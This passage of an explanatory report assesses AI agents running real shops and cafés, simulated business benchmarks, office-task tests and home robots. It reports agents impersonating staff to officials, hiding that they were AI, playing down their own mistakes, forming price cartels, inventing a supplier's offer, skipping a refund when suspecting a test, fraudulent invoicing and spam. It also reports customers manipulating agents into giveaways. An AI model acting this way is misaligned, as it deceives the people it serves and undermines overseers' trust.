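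The second phase went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. By then Claudius was also selling in New York and London. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of weekly results showing heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October.

We can't say how much of this improvement came from better models, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same months and didn't test them separately. Anthropic gives a lot of the credit to procedures. In the first phase, Claudius would answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions made it research both before answering. Prices rose and deliveries took longer, but the quotes were realistic. The tools also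 helped, because Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item and collect a customer's money before placing an order.

Adding agents had mixed results. Anthropic gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects the business made money despite Cash. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, and the two sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". A third agent, Clothius, was more useful. It designed and sold branded merchandise, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink.

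The Decoder concludes that structure mattered more than raw intelligence. That is plausible, but other changes around the same time may also have helped. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, just before the profitable weeks began. The customers, Anthropic's own staff, were also getting tired of pressing Claudius for deals. To separate these causes, someone would have to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old ones.

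The profit also depended on a lot of unpaid help. Claudius couldn't make payments, so a person had to approve every purchase. People delivered the goods, filled the shelves and helped the agents get out of awkward agreements with customers. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made it much easier to sell tungsten cubes at a profit. Anthropic doesn't say whether its profit figures account for this labour or the cost of running the models. Project Vend may be a first success at running an unattended kiosk, but only if those costs were small.

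Anthropic let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom, to see how Claudius coped with customers outside the company. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). It happened quickly, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). The newsroom was an unusually hard test, because most shops don't have customers who spend their working hours trying to trick the owner, but a shop that a few determined people can bankrupt needs supervision.

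### Andon Market

Andon Labs then decided that vending machines had become "too easy" for the best models, according to an announcement quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. It signed a three-year lease, at $7,500 a month, on a shop in Cow Hollow, a fashionable part of San Francisco. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card and told it to make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026.

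Luna got the shop open with little trouble. It found contractors online, arranged rubbish collection and an alarm system, and held about 20 job interviews by video call with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. Andon Labs legally employs the staff, guarantees their pay, and uses software that alerts the company when Luna breaks its instructions. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the website of the shop, Andon Market, Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asked a human "Board" when it got stuck, though an agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence.

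Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In May, Observer reported that the shop wasn't profitable. Luna estimated costs of about $14,300 a month and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000, which implies a monthly loss of $6,300 to $8,300.

The shop's balance fell by about $39,000, from $100,000 to $61,200, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. World Journal's *AI當老闆也會炒人 全美首店開業4個月卻虧4萬元*, a Chinese-language article based on reporting by The San Francisco Standard, puts the loss at $40,000. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade report, says a little over $60,000 was left in September. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a New York Times report, says the shop was "down $62,000" after four months,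 and The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* repeats the figure. That is probably the amount left rather than the amount lost.

Even this figure probably understates the shop's real loss. According to etailment, the shop took in roughly $20,000 over about five months, and the AI model cost about the same. Five months' rent is $37,500. If Luna's account had paid for both the model and the rent, revenue would have roughly covered the model, and the rent would explain $37,500 of the fall, leaving almost nothing for wages, stock and decoration. Andon Labs must therefore have paid some of the costs separately. In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, a shop attendant said that Anthropic and Andon Labs would cover rent and operations for three years.

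Low sales are the shop's basic problem. It took in about $4,000 a month, roughly half its rent. If Luna sold everything for twice what it had paid, it would need $15,000 of sales a month to cover the rent alone. The model cost another $4,000 a month, probably less than a full-time shop manager earns in San Francisco, so a busier shop might be able to afford it.

The shop's appearance, stock and pricing help explain its low sales. When a New York Times reporter visited in April, the front windows were empty and there was no sign outside. The stock included two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Nothing had a price tag. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reported that customers had to pick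 up a telephone and ask Luna, because the employees apparently didn't know all the prices either. Luna later charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25.

Things hadn't improved much by September, when the local news site SFGate visited. Slashdot headlined that story "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast".

### The dismissal

On 14 August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. World Journal lists other complaints, such as leaving the shop unattended, taking the company card home and throwing away good stock.

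Luna wrote an attendance policy in an employee handbook after the shop opened, then lost track of it and gave no warning for months. Goryachev (2026) points out in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule* that Luna acted only after a human asked it to look. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for existing policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended "parting ways", and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. After finding the policy, Luna did the rest properly, including telling the other staff. But it then recommended a replacement who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview, according to Barmann (2026) in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow*.

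News reports called this the first time an AI had fired a human, but it is better evidence of how much prompting Luna needed. A person noticed the problem, and Luna then applied a written rule to a record of late arrivals. Noticing problems is the harder part of managing staff.

### The Stockholm café

Andon Café opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini rather than Claude. Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* tentatively identifies the version as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mona had a budget of about $21,000 and instructions to run a profitable café and be friendly. It signed contracts for electricity and internet, obtained permits, opened accounts with bakeries and other wholesalers, and hired two baristas. Fortune (2026) reports that Mona screened the applications, held the phone interviews and made the offers itself.

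Sweden's digital identity system, BankID, requires a person, so Mona chose suppliers that didn't ask for it. Mona signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices, according to tportal's Croatian report *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*. People had to register the business and file its taxes.

The café took 10,000 kronor (about $1,068) in its first week and had about 50 to 80 visitors a day in early May, some of whom came out of curiosity, according to *В Стокгольме открылось кафе, которым управляет искусственный интеллект* (2026) from Turkmenistan Live, a minor outlet. By 12 May, the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its budget, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026), which cites an Associated Press story.

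Landymore blames needless supplies for the spending. But according to Sábado's *Café experimental sueco tem baristas humanos*, a Portuguese version of the same Associated Press story, much of the money went on setting up the café, and Andon Labs expected it to make a profit eventually. Furniture and permits are a one-off cost for any café, so we can learn little about Mona from the first month's spending.

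The November figures are more damaging, because the set-up costs were long past. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that the café logs fewer than ten purchases on most days. Mona's token costs, the fees for the text that the model reads and writes, match or exceed the day's revenue on many of them. If each purchase came to $10, nine of them would bring in $90, which probably wouldn't pay one barista for a full day. (Some other reports that month still gave the spring figures for sales and savings as if they were current.)

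### Memory and planning

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Older messages drop out and are lost unless the scaffold stores them. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed this for Mona's worst purchases, because Mona had no record of an order once it had left the context window. The café ended up with 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a handful of staff. Luna's forgotten handbook looks like a similar failure.

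Developers may be able to fix such problems without a better model. An ordinary stock list would have given Mona the information about the gloves. Similarly, Claudius did better once it had access to the price it had paid for each item.

In its first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that had no stove, a mistake that a better memory wouldn't have prevented. When the baristas pointed out the problem, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they said the eggs would probably explode. To deal with fresh tomatoes spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on both orders and on the "Hall of Shame" shelf where the baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases. Mona also bought too much bread on some days and ordered it too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

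Luna's planning wasn't much better. It once failed to schedule anyone for three days and then sent messages that played down the mistake, according to ABC7 New York's *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*. The Hustle mentions misprinted mugs and $700 worth of prints of Luna's own art.

Feedback in shops is slow and noisy, so we would expect the trouble the agents had with stock, prices and rotas. Erdil's evolutionary argument doesn't explain that trouble, but these trials didn't test either explanation.

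### Judging people

Luna approved every request for time off, even late ones that left the shop unstaffed and forced it to close. It also excused all 27 late arrivals. In July, an employee warned Luna of a half-hour delay, then went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late, which Luna recorded as "no issue". When an employee asked for a small advance on wages, Luna offered to send the money through Venmo, a payment app on which it had no account. It also posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel. Both agents sent staff messages at night.

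Success reports that Luna paid women $2 an hour less than the man it had hired. With so few employees, the gap could reflect different duties, but an owner would still want to know the reason. According to etailment, Andon Labs has had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the employees kept the rules in mind themselves.

One employee, Kaia Rivera, called Luna probably the most lenient boss she had ever had, but said she had to "boss the boss" because it forgot things. Ynetnews quotes employees who found having an algorithmic boss "nauseating" and "disgusting".

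Lukas Petersson, the chief executive of Andon Labs, blamed the losses on leniency and a lack of business intuition. Leniency can't explain much of the loss. The shop took about $130 a day, so even if each of the 27 late arrivals had cost a full day's sales, the total would be about $3,500, or 9% of the fall in the balance. Unreliable opening hours may also have driven some customers away for good, and the shop lost a little more on the days it closed because everyone was on leave. But poor stock, high prices and rent far too high for its sales must account for most of the loss.

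Petersson also mentioned tests in which more ruthless models made more money. An owner might therefore earn more with an AI manager that treats the staff worse.

### Resisting persuasion

Claudius was easy to exploit because it was eager to please. An engineer at Anthropic proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both Claudius and Cash were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a large group had voted to name the new AI boss "Big Dawg". Claudius eventually announced that a human employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training models to be helpful, which leads them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

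Luna was harder for customers to fool than Claudius. A visitor told Axios that he had tried and failed to bargain over a $75 hoodie and to get Luna to explain its profit margins. This is only one customer, but Claudius would probably have given him a discount. The dismissed employee had more success. Luna once agreed to let the employee buy snacks with the company card, then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway.

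### Working without senses

An agent that manages through messages and databases has only the information that somebody has recorded. Mona sent the police a sketch of the planned outdoor seating without ever having seen the street, and they returned the application for revision. It also invited applicants to interviews at the café, where it couldn't meet them. Luna had security cameras, and it changed the employee handbook after the footage showed someone looking at a phone during a quiet hour. Even with the cameras, it didn't put up a sign.

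Better sensors won't necessarily solve this. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* that Starbucks gave up an automated stock-counting system after nine months because it miscounted supplies and slowed baristas down. The system only counted stock and didn't manage anything, but the case is still useful evidence because Starbucks is a large chain with no connection to Andon Labs.

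Some misconduct doesn't fit any of these kinds. While applying for an alcohol licence, Mona wrote to officials in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it thought they would take a human more seriously. After a warning it promised to stop, but it soon did the same in another colleague's name. Luna sometimes chose not to tell job applicants that it was an AI because this might put good ones off. Both agents deceived people because it seemed useful, not because they had forgotten something or given in to pressure. A human manager who did the same might be fired even if the business was profitable that year.

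### Would a person have done better?

Andon Labs didn't give a human manager a similar shop with the same rent and budget, so nobody knows how much of the loss was the AI's fault. Petersson thinks a human boss would have fired the employee who was late much sooner, which is probably right, but that is an opinion about one decision.

Many new shops also lose money in their first months. A useful comparison would be the first-year profits of independent gift shops that pay a similar rent. Survival rates are less useful, because an owner can keep funding an unprofitable business for years. Roughly one in five new American businesses closes within a year, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, but the founders of Andon Labs hope to run the shop for the full three years of the lease, whatever it earns. Luna also didn't choose the rent, and perhaps no manager with so little experience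 of the neighbourhood could have made a boutique profitable at that address.

Publicity makes the comparison even harder. Euronews (2026) found that many customers came to the café to see how AI might change everyday jobs, and SFist expected the shop's main customers to be tourists interested in AI. An ordinary new business doesn't get newspaper coverage on several continents, so the agents probably had more visitors than a human manager would have had, and they still lost money. But some of those visitors came to test the AI rather than to shop, and employees who knew they were part of an experiment had less reason to take it seriously. The attendant who spoke to Axios said they weren't pushing sales.

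The models changed during the trials, so the results can't be attributed to any single one. Luna was running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it opened the shop, and most of the reports don't identify the model behind a particular mistake. Luna was still lenient on the newer model, Claude Fable 5, which it was using when it recorded "no issue" in July.

Andon Labs also gains from attention whether its agents do well or badly because, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, it mainly sells evaluations to AI companies. Barmann calls the shop a stunt with no clear purpose beyond marketing. The company also chooses which stories to publish, and exploding eggs get more attention than a month of correct bread orders. Its co-founder Axel Backlund complained to Observer that people who focus on the failures miss how capable the agents are. The reported losses are more trustworthy than the stories, since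 a company that promotes AI managers has little reason to invent losses, but figures from an outside auditor would be more trustworthy than either.

The comparison with mathematics also isn't quite fair to the AI shopkeepers. NPR estimates that the computing for the Navier–Stokes proof cost at least 300 times Luna's bill for five months, and nobody expected the theorem to earn that money back. A shop that takes in $4,000 a month can't spend more on its manager than it already does, so an agent might need to become much cheaper as well as much better.

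Even without a controlled trial, some of the agents' mistakes are clear, such as buying 120 eggs for a café without a stove and not telling customers what things cost. The trials are good evidence that the agents of 2026 couldn't run a small shop without frequent correction, but much weaker evidence of how far they fall short of an ordinary manager. Andon Labs has already replayed the dismissal case on seven AI models. To compare the models with people, it could give the same messages and attendance records to a few dozen experienced shop managers and see when each would have issued a warning.

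## How do AI agents score on simulated businesses and paid remote work?

Simulations avoid some of the problems with Andon Labs' shop and café. Researchers can give every model the same customers and suppliers, rerun the same year several times and compare the models with a simple rule or a human player. In the best-known simulation, the leading AI agents now make steady profits.

### The first Vending-Bench

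*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with twelve slots. The agent looked for wholesalers with a search engine, ordered stock by email, set prices and paid $2 a day for the location. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, using information about the real companies. A formula determined each day's sales from prices, weather, the day of the week and the variety on offer. A second agent stood in for the person who would fill the machine. The final score was the agent's cash plus its unsold stock at cost price.

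Each model played five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218, while GPT-4o averaged $335. A person who played once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. The human player thought they were very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played, but every model had runs that failed.

The collapses usually began with a small mistake. The agent would try to fill the machine on the morning of the delivery date in a wholesaler's email, when the goods arrived later that day and it only had to wait. In one run, Sonnet instead declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a wholesaler legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In another run, o3-mini spent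 about 1,300 messages describing the tools it was going to use without ever using them.

The agents in the simulation mostly failed because they misread a situation and never went back to check. Poor memory may explain Mona's 3,000 rubber gloves, but it doesn't explain these collapses well. Each model could see only the last 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its history, plus its notes. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after that space had filled up, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before. A smaller model did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it more memory.

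### Vending-Bench 2

*Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 and the daily fee but runs for a year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. Andon Labs made it harder by adding problems from its real vending machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods after agreeing to a deal. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agents also get better tools for notes and reminders.

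In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. They also find good prices by bargaining persistently or looking for better suppliers. The leading models of 2026 have therefore largely overcome the collapses of early 2025, at least in this simulation.

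AI agents are still far from the best possible result. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year. Astra earned about a quarter of that, though nobody has shown that a person would do so well. The record score has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, it would take nearly five years to reach $63,000, but a single better strategy could close much of the gap at once.

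Newer models don't always do better. In *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk named after the simulation, Petersson (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both scored below the older Opus 4.7. He linked Opus 4.8's lower score to Anthropic's decision to remove part of its training meant to develop business skills. If he is right, agents learn some of this skill through specific practice, not just by becoming more intelligent. Nobody has tested that explanation separately, and it doesn't cover Fable 5.

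### Larger simulated firms

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) put each agent in charge of 20 vending machines at factories, campuses, homes, shops and offices for 180 simulated days. The agent started with 40,000 yuan, chose from 1,372 products and supplied all the machines from one warehouse. Each refill visit cost 35 yuan. Shi and colleagues based demand on six months of sales from 99 real machines, but had to assume how customers would react to prices.

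They also wrote a simple program to do the same job, using a formula from the 1950s that balances the cost of running out against the cost of having too much. If a missed sale loses 3 yuan of profit and an unsold item loses 1, then under this formula the program should stock enough to meet demand 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75% of the time. The program estimated demand from the last 30 days of sales, refilled the machines weekly and tried out small price changes.

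| Manager | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Average share of shelf space filled | Share of stock wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 89% | 0.60% |
| Simple program | 211 | 65% | 0.17% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 61% | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 82% | 1.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 32% | 0.16% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42% | 0.60% |

All 15 runs, three per model, made money. Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, and it did so in all three of its runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of the days, even though the warehouse held products for them. DeepSeek restocked too often, once paying 35 yuan for a visit to add four items to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day.

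Few of the agents seemed to improve with experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly towards the end than near the beginning. Holidays and weather also changed, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn, but some of their mistakes also suggest it. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more of a product than the warehouse held, got an error and corrected the order. Five days later, it made the same mistake and corrected it again. This is the weakness Patel described, where a lesson from one day doesn't reliably change what the model does later.

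CEO-Bench, from researchers at Princeton University, simulates a software company for 500 days. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, then decides on prices, advertising, research and customer support, and negotiates with business clients. It can't directly see how satisfied customers are, and research may take weeks to produce results. Only three models finished with more than $1 million, and a simple set of rules beat nearly all the models, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*.

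Both results should make us cautious about calling an agent a good manager just because it makes a profit. It may only mean that profits are easy to make in the simulated market. Comparing the agent with a fixed rule is a better test, and one model has passed it on AutoVend, in one simulated world.

### Why simulated profits haven't carried over to real premises

Vending-Bench 2 is a poor test of running a shop with staff. The simulated location costs $2 a day, while Andon Market's rent is about $250 a day. The simulation has no wages, and its score leaves out the cost of the model, which used up most of the revenue at Andon Market. Real vending machines are a fairer comparison, and the gap is smaller there because Claudius became profitable in late 2025, with a lot of unpaid help. Real machines are also small businesses, and seven of them had taken in just over $14,000 in total by August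 2025, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

A more basic difference is that simulated customers turn up by themselves. If the agent stocks a sensible product at a sensible price, the formula produces sales. A real business has to attract customers, and according to Petersson, Andon Market had made only 512 sales by 22 June, an average of about six a day since it opened.

Two tests with real money show how hard it is for agents to find customers:

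- In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each invented and ran five businesses, including one that printed funeral programmes. All 15 lost money, and ten sold nothing. OpenAI's model lost the least, $89 per business on average, without making a sale. Anthropic's made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203.
- Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 sent spam to job seekers. Almost every agent spent most of the time asleep by choice.

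Few people could start a profitable business in three days either, and *Make Me a Million-Bench* apparently lasted only 77 hours, with $1,000 per business, according to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), an AI-written summary and so a weak source. In that time, an agent that does nothing will beat one that pays for advertising. The losses are therefore weak evidence about management, but the invoices and spam are a bad sign even in a short test.

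The first Vending-Bench also paused while the model was thinking, and each action moved the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours. In a real business, many customers can write at once. In June 2026, Fortune reported on Vendo, an agent that ran a vending machine for its staff. Vendo refused a request backed by a forged letter on hotel notepaper, so it was harder to fool than Claudius had been in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. But it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived together. iamleppert's account of fast-food management also attributed the difficulty to the number of things to handle at once.

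Real customers also try things that a simulation's designers may not think of. A customer emailed Mona, the café's agent, to claim a 99% discount, and Mona explained how to get the barista to apply it. Petersson said this was part of the reason for replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5, after the café had lost nearly $6,000 before fixed costs. The new model was much harder to manipulate, and results improved a little. It also turned down an influencer who offered publicity in return for something free, an offer Petersson thought might have been worth accepting. The two models' results can't be compared fairly, because Gemini ran the café during its opening weeks, when it was getting newspaper coverage.

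Some simulated profit may also depend on behaviour that would get a real business into trouble. Competing agents have formed price cartels, and one invented a rival supplier's lower offer to get a better deal. Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customer was only part of the simulation. If models act differently when they suspect a test, a good score is weaker evidence of what they would do in a real shop. Andon Labs is trying to address this by turning situations from its real businesses into repeatable tests. After one of its AI radio presenters accepted a listener's request for a Nazi marching song, Andon Labs replayed the request 25 times to each of four models. Two refused every time, and Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of the trials.

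### Office tasks and freelance projects

Other researchers test ordinary computer work, where an employer or client has already decided what needs doing. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, uses tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task asks for a single deliverable, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Other professionals in the same occupation compared the model's version with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. In autumn 2025, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons.

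*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. Human reviewers decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

The two tests appeared within weeks of each other, so better models can't explain the difference. The freelance projects had taken people about 29 hours on average, compared with about 7 for a GDPval task. Many of the projects also needed video, sound or 3D models, which language models handled badly at the time. All these scores are more than a year old, and every model in the Vending-Bench 2 top ten is newer. The scores are evidence of the order in which skills arrived, but a poor guide to what AI can do in December 2026.

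*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether an agent can use a computer to complete long professional tasks. It has 108 workflows, which may involve several programs and files, and the median one takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). Software checks the final state of the computer and gives two scores. The full-completion score counts only workflows the agent got entirely right, while the partial score gives credit for each correct part.

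In June 2026, the reported full-completion score was 20.6%. OpenAI later reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but that was a partial score, so the two can't be compared directly. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) gives both kinds of score for one model, Qwen-CUA-Max, which fully completed 21.2% of the workflows and had a partial score of 53.3%. On the workflows it didn't finish, it must have earned about 41% of the available credit on average.

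From those numbers, we can only roughly estimate Astra's full completion rate based on its partial score. If the ratio between its two scores was the same as Qwen-CUA-Max's, Astra completed about 29% of the workflows. If it instead earned the same 41% on the workflows it didn't finish, it completed about 54%. The difference would matter a lot to an employer, because somebody has to find and finish whatever the agent left undone.

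### Is the problem length, vagueness or other people?

Task length alone can't be the main obstacle. The best agents can keep a simulated vending machine business going for a year, yet in June 2026 agents failed to finish most workflows that take a person an hour or two. Scoring explains some of the difference, because a shop can make a profit for the year despite a bad order, but one wrong figure can make a whole workflow count as a failure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that agents in OSWorld 2.0 had trouble keeping track of constraints, information from earlier steps and things not visible on the screen, and checking their results. Agents on AutoVend made similar mistakes by ordering without checking the stock of each product.

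How vague a task is seems to matter more. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better on GDPval when they had more context for a task. A freelancer might have to ask the client for that context. Starting a business from nothing is even vaguer, and agents have done worst at that. But each of these comparisons changes more than one thing at once. A better test would give the same agents the same projects, first with a full brief and then with a short one, and provide a client who answers questions.

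The scores on Vending-Bench 2 support a more optimistic view, that practical skill is improving much as mathematics did but started later. The top models no longer have the frequent collapses of early 2025, and GPT-6.1 Sol has beaten a respectable stock-control program. This progress is in ordering and pricing, where a simulation can calculate the result of every decision. Neither Vending-Bench 2 nor AutoVend includes employees who arrive late or ask for the same day off, so an agent could get a perfect score on both and still manage people as badly as Luna.

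## How far have robots got with routine physical work?

The original paradox concerned seeing, moving and handling objects, tasks that Andon Labs left to people. By late 2026, robots could make beds and fold towels in homes they had never entered, but they were slow and often failed. Driverless taxis have got much further, providing more than 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026.

Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) warned that although humanoid robots can run and do backflips, many still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. Everyday tasks like these are a better test of routine physical work than backflips, which people also find hard.

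### Chores in laboratories and unfamiliar homes

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for robots, such as washing a greasy pan and making a peanut butter sandwich. He thought the hardest might take a year or more. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops AI models for robots, completed 11 of them within about three months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Its robots were still unreliable, with an average success rate of 52% according to the company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025).

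Researchers who tested Physical Intelligence's earlier models also got mixed results. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), four models trained on 100 demonstrations of folding shorts each failed all 50 attempts. With 200 demonstrations, the company's π0 succeeded 52% of the time, while the other three still failed every time. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a later model, π0.5, folded a towel in all five attempts, but opened an oven door in only three of five and stacked blocks in two. When conditions changed, it folded the towel four times and never stacked the blocks. Five attempts is a very small sample. A robot that succeeds 60% of the time would succeed in all five in about one test in 13.

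Partial credit can also make a robot look more useful than it is. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports 86.6% success at clearing a table, but each of the three steps counts for a third of the score. Over ten trials, that score means the robot completed 26 of 30 steps, so it cleared the whole table six to eight times.

In September 2026, Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, ran a stricter test, putting robots running its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes where it had collected no data. Figure had trained the model on the three chores elsewhere, but the toys, towels and bedding were new. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the robot had to finish the whole task within a time limit, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person stepped in for safety. The robots completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to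 Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. These results come from the company and have not been independently peer-reviewed, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*.

The lowest success rate was 40%, for tidying a living room, according to a Taiwanese report, NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！* The robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket. If there were 14 toys, all equally difficult, a 40% chance of collecting them all corresponds to a success rate of about 94% per toy. To tidy the room 95% of the time, the robot would need a success rate of 99.6% per toy, which means failing about one-seventeenth as often.

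Speed is also a problem. In one of Figure's videos, a robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了* (2026). Most people could do it in under one. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that a Chinese robot called SeeLight S1 took almost eight minutes to fetch bread, heat chicken in a microwave and serve breakfast in a model apartment in Wuhan.

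Some of the difficulty lies in the robots' bodies. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) compared Physical Intelligence's newer model with ten experienced operators who steered the same two-armed industrial robot by remote control. Neither the model nor the operators had folded a shirt with that robot before. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts and the operators in 80.6%. The operators would presumably have improved with practice, and would have done far better with their own hands.

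| Chore | Success on the whole task | What was new to the robot | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding shorts, π0 | 52% | Nothing | Researchers comparing several models |
| Clearing a table | 60–80% | Little or nothing | The model's developers |
| Folding a shirt, π0.7 | 80% | The type of robot | The model's developers |
| Making a bed, Helix 2.5 | 67% | Home and bedding | The model's developers |
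| Folding towels, Helix 2.5 | 62% | Home and towels | The model's developers |
| Collecting toys, Helix 2.5 | 40% | Home and toys | The model's developers |

### Unfamiliar kitchens and hidden helpers

Ai and colleagues also tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in its training data. The robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row to do jobs such as tidying up and wiping spills. Across all their experiments, success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

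The robot needed more help with cooking. It couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, so a person had to talk it through the job with instructions like "open the air fryer". According to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026), this guidance raised the success rate with the air fryer from 5% to 95%. Ai and colleagues then trained a second model on such instructions, and it guided the robot about as well as the person had. They say they can't be sure which tasks were really new, because the training data is so large and included similar appliances.

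Robots for sale also depend on people. The company 1X advertises its NEO home robot for $20,000 with basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise harder jobs, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A customer that packs orders using models from Physical Intelligence has a "remote intervention team". Remote help adds little cost if one worker can look after 50 robots, but if each robot needs its own worker, the customer has only moved the job somewhere else.

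Physical Intelligence opened wider access to its models in October 2026, so that other companies can adapt them to their own robots. It still had no revenue that month, although investors were discussing a valuation of about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

### Why robots have so little to learn from

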